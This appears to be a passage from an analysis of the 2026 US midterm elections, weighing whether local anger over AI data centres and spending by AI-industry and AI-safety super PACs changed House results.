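It is harder to show that this anger lost Republicans seats. Newsweek rated members of Congress on AI policy and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the next day were AI "boosters", but boosters were common in the party, whose members averaged 3.64 out of 5 on data centres. If 80% of endangered Republicans were boosters, about 12 of the 15 losers would be expected to be boosters even if their positions on AI had no effect on the results.

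Tech Oversight's own comparison also weakens the case. In 2018, the last midterm with Trump in the White House, House Democrats gained 41 seats by campaigning against health insurers, so a wave of about that size can evidently happen without data centres as an issue. Aronoff (2026), in *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*, points to one surprise win, in New Jersey's 2nd district, where data centres might have decided the result. Local anger could well decide a close seat like that, but more than 40 seats changed hands.

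AI money may even have hurt some of the candidates it was meant to help. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews ran advertisements calling her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline" and presenting her as more interested in the president's data centre than in living costs. Leading the Future's new committee for candidates who favoured data centres spent its entire $2.5 million on Graham, according to Transformer. In North Carolina, an advertisement attacked Buckhout for being backed by AI super PACs. Graham and Buckhout both lost, though they might have lost anyway.

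### What each network made of the result

Leading the Future said it was committed for several elections and that "2028 will show who actually cares". It has money left to try again. Stan reports that Sam Altman said in October, before the vote, that AI money in politics was clearly not working, though the president of his company was one of the network's largest donors.

Guardrails Alliance has said it aims to make AI money "politically toxic". The attacks on Graham and Buckhout suggest some progress, but a better test will be whether candidates in 2028 turn the money down.

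The industry's side did badly, but Public First had little to do with that. Public First called the result "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", and Carson said, "We showed our might." But the group spent about 57% of its money on Bores, who lost, and only about 5% on the races of the three Democrats in the table who won. The defeats of the Republicans it backed may matter more in the long run. It had backed candidates in both parties so that AI safety would not become a Democratic cause, and an AI bill cannot survive a Trump veto without Republican votes.
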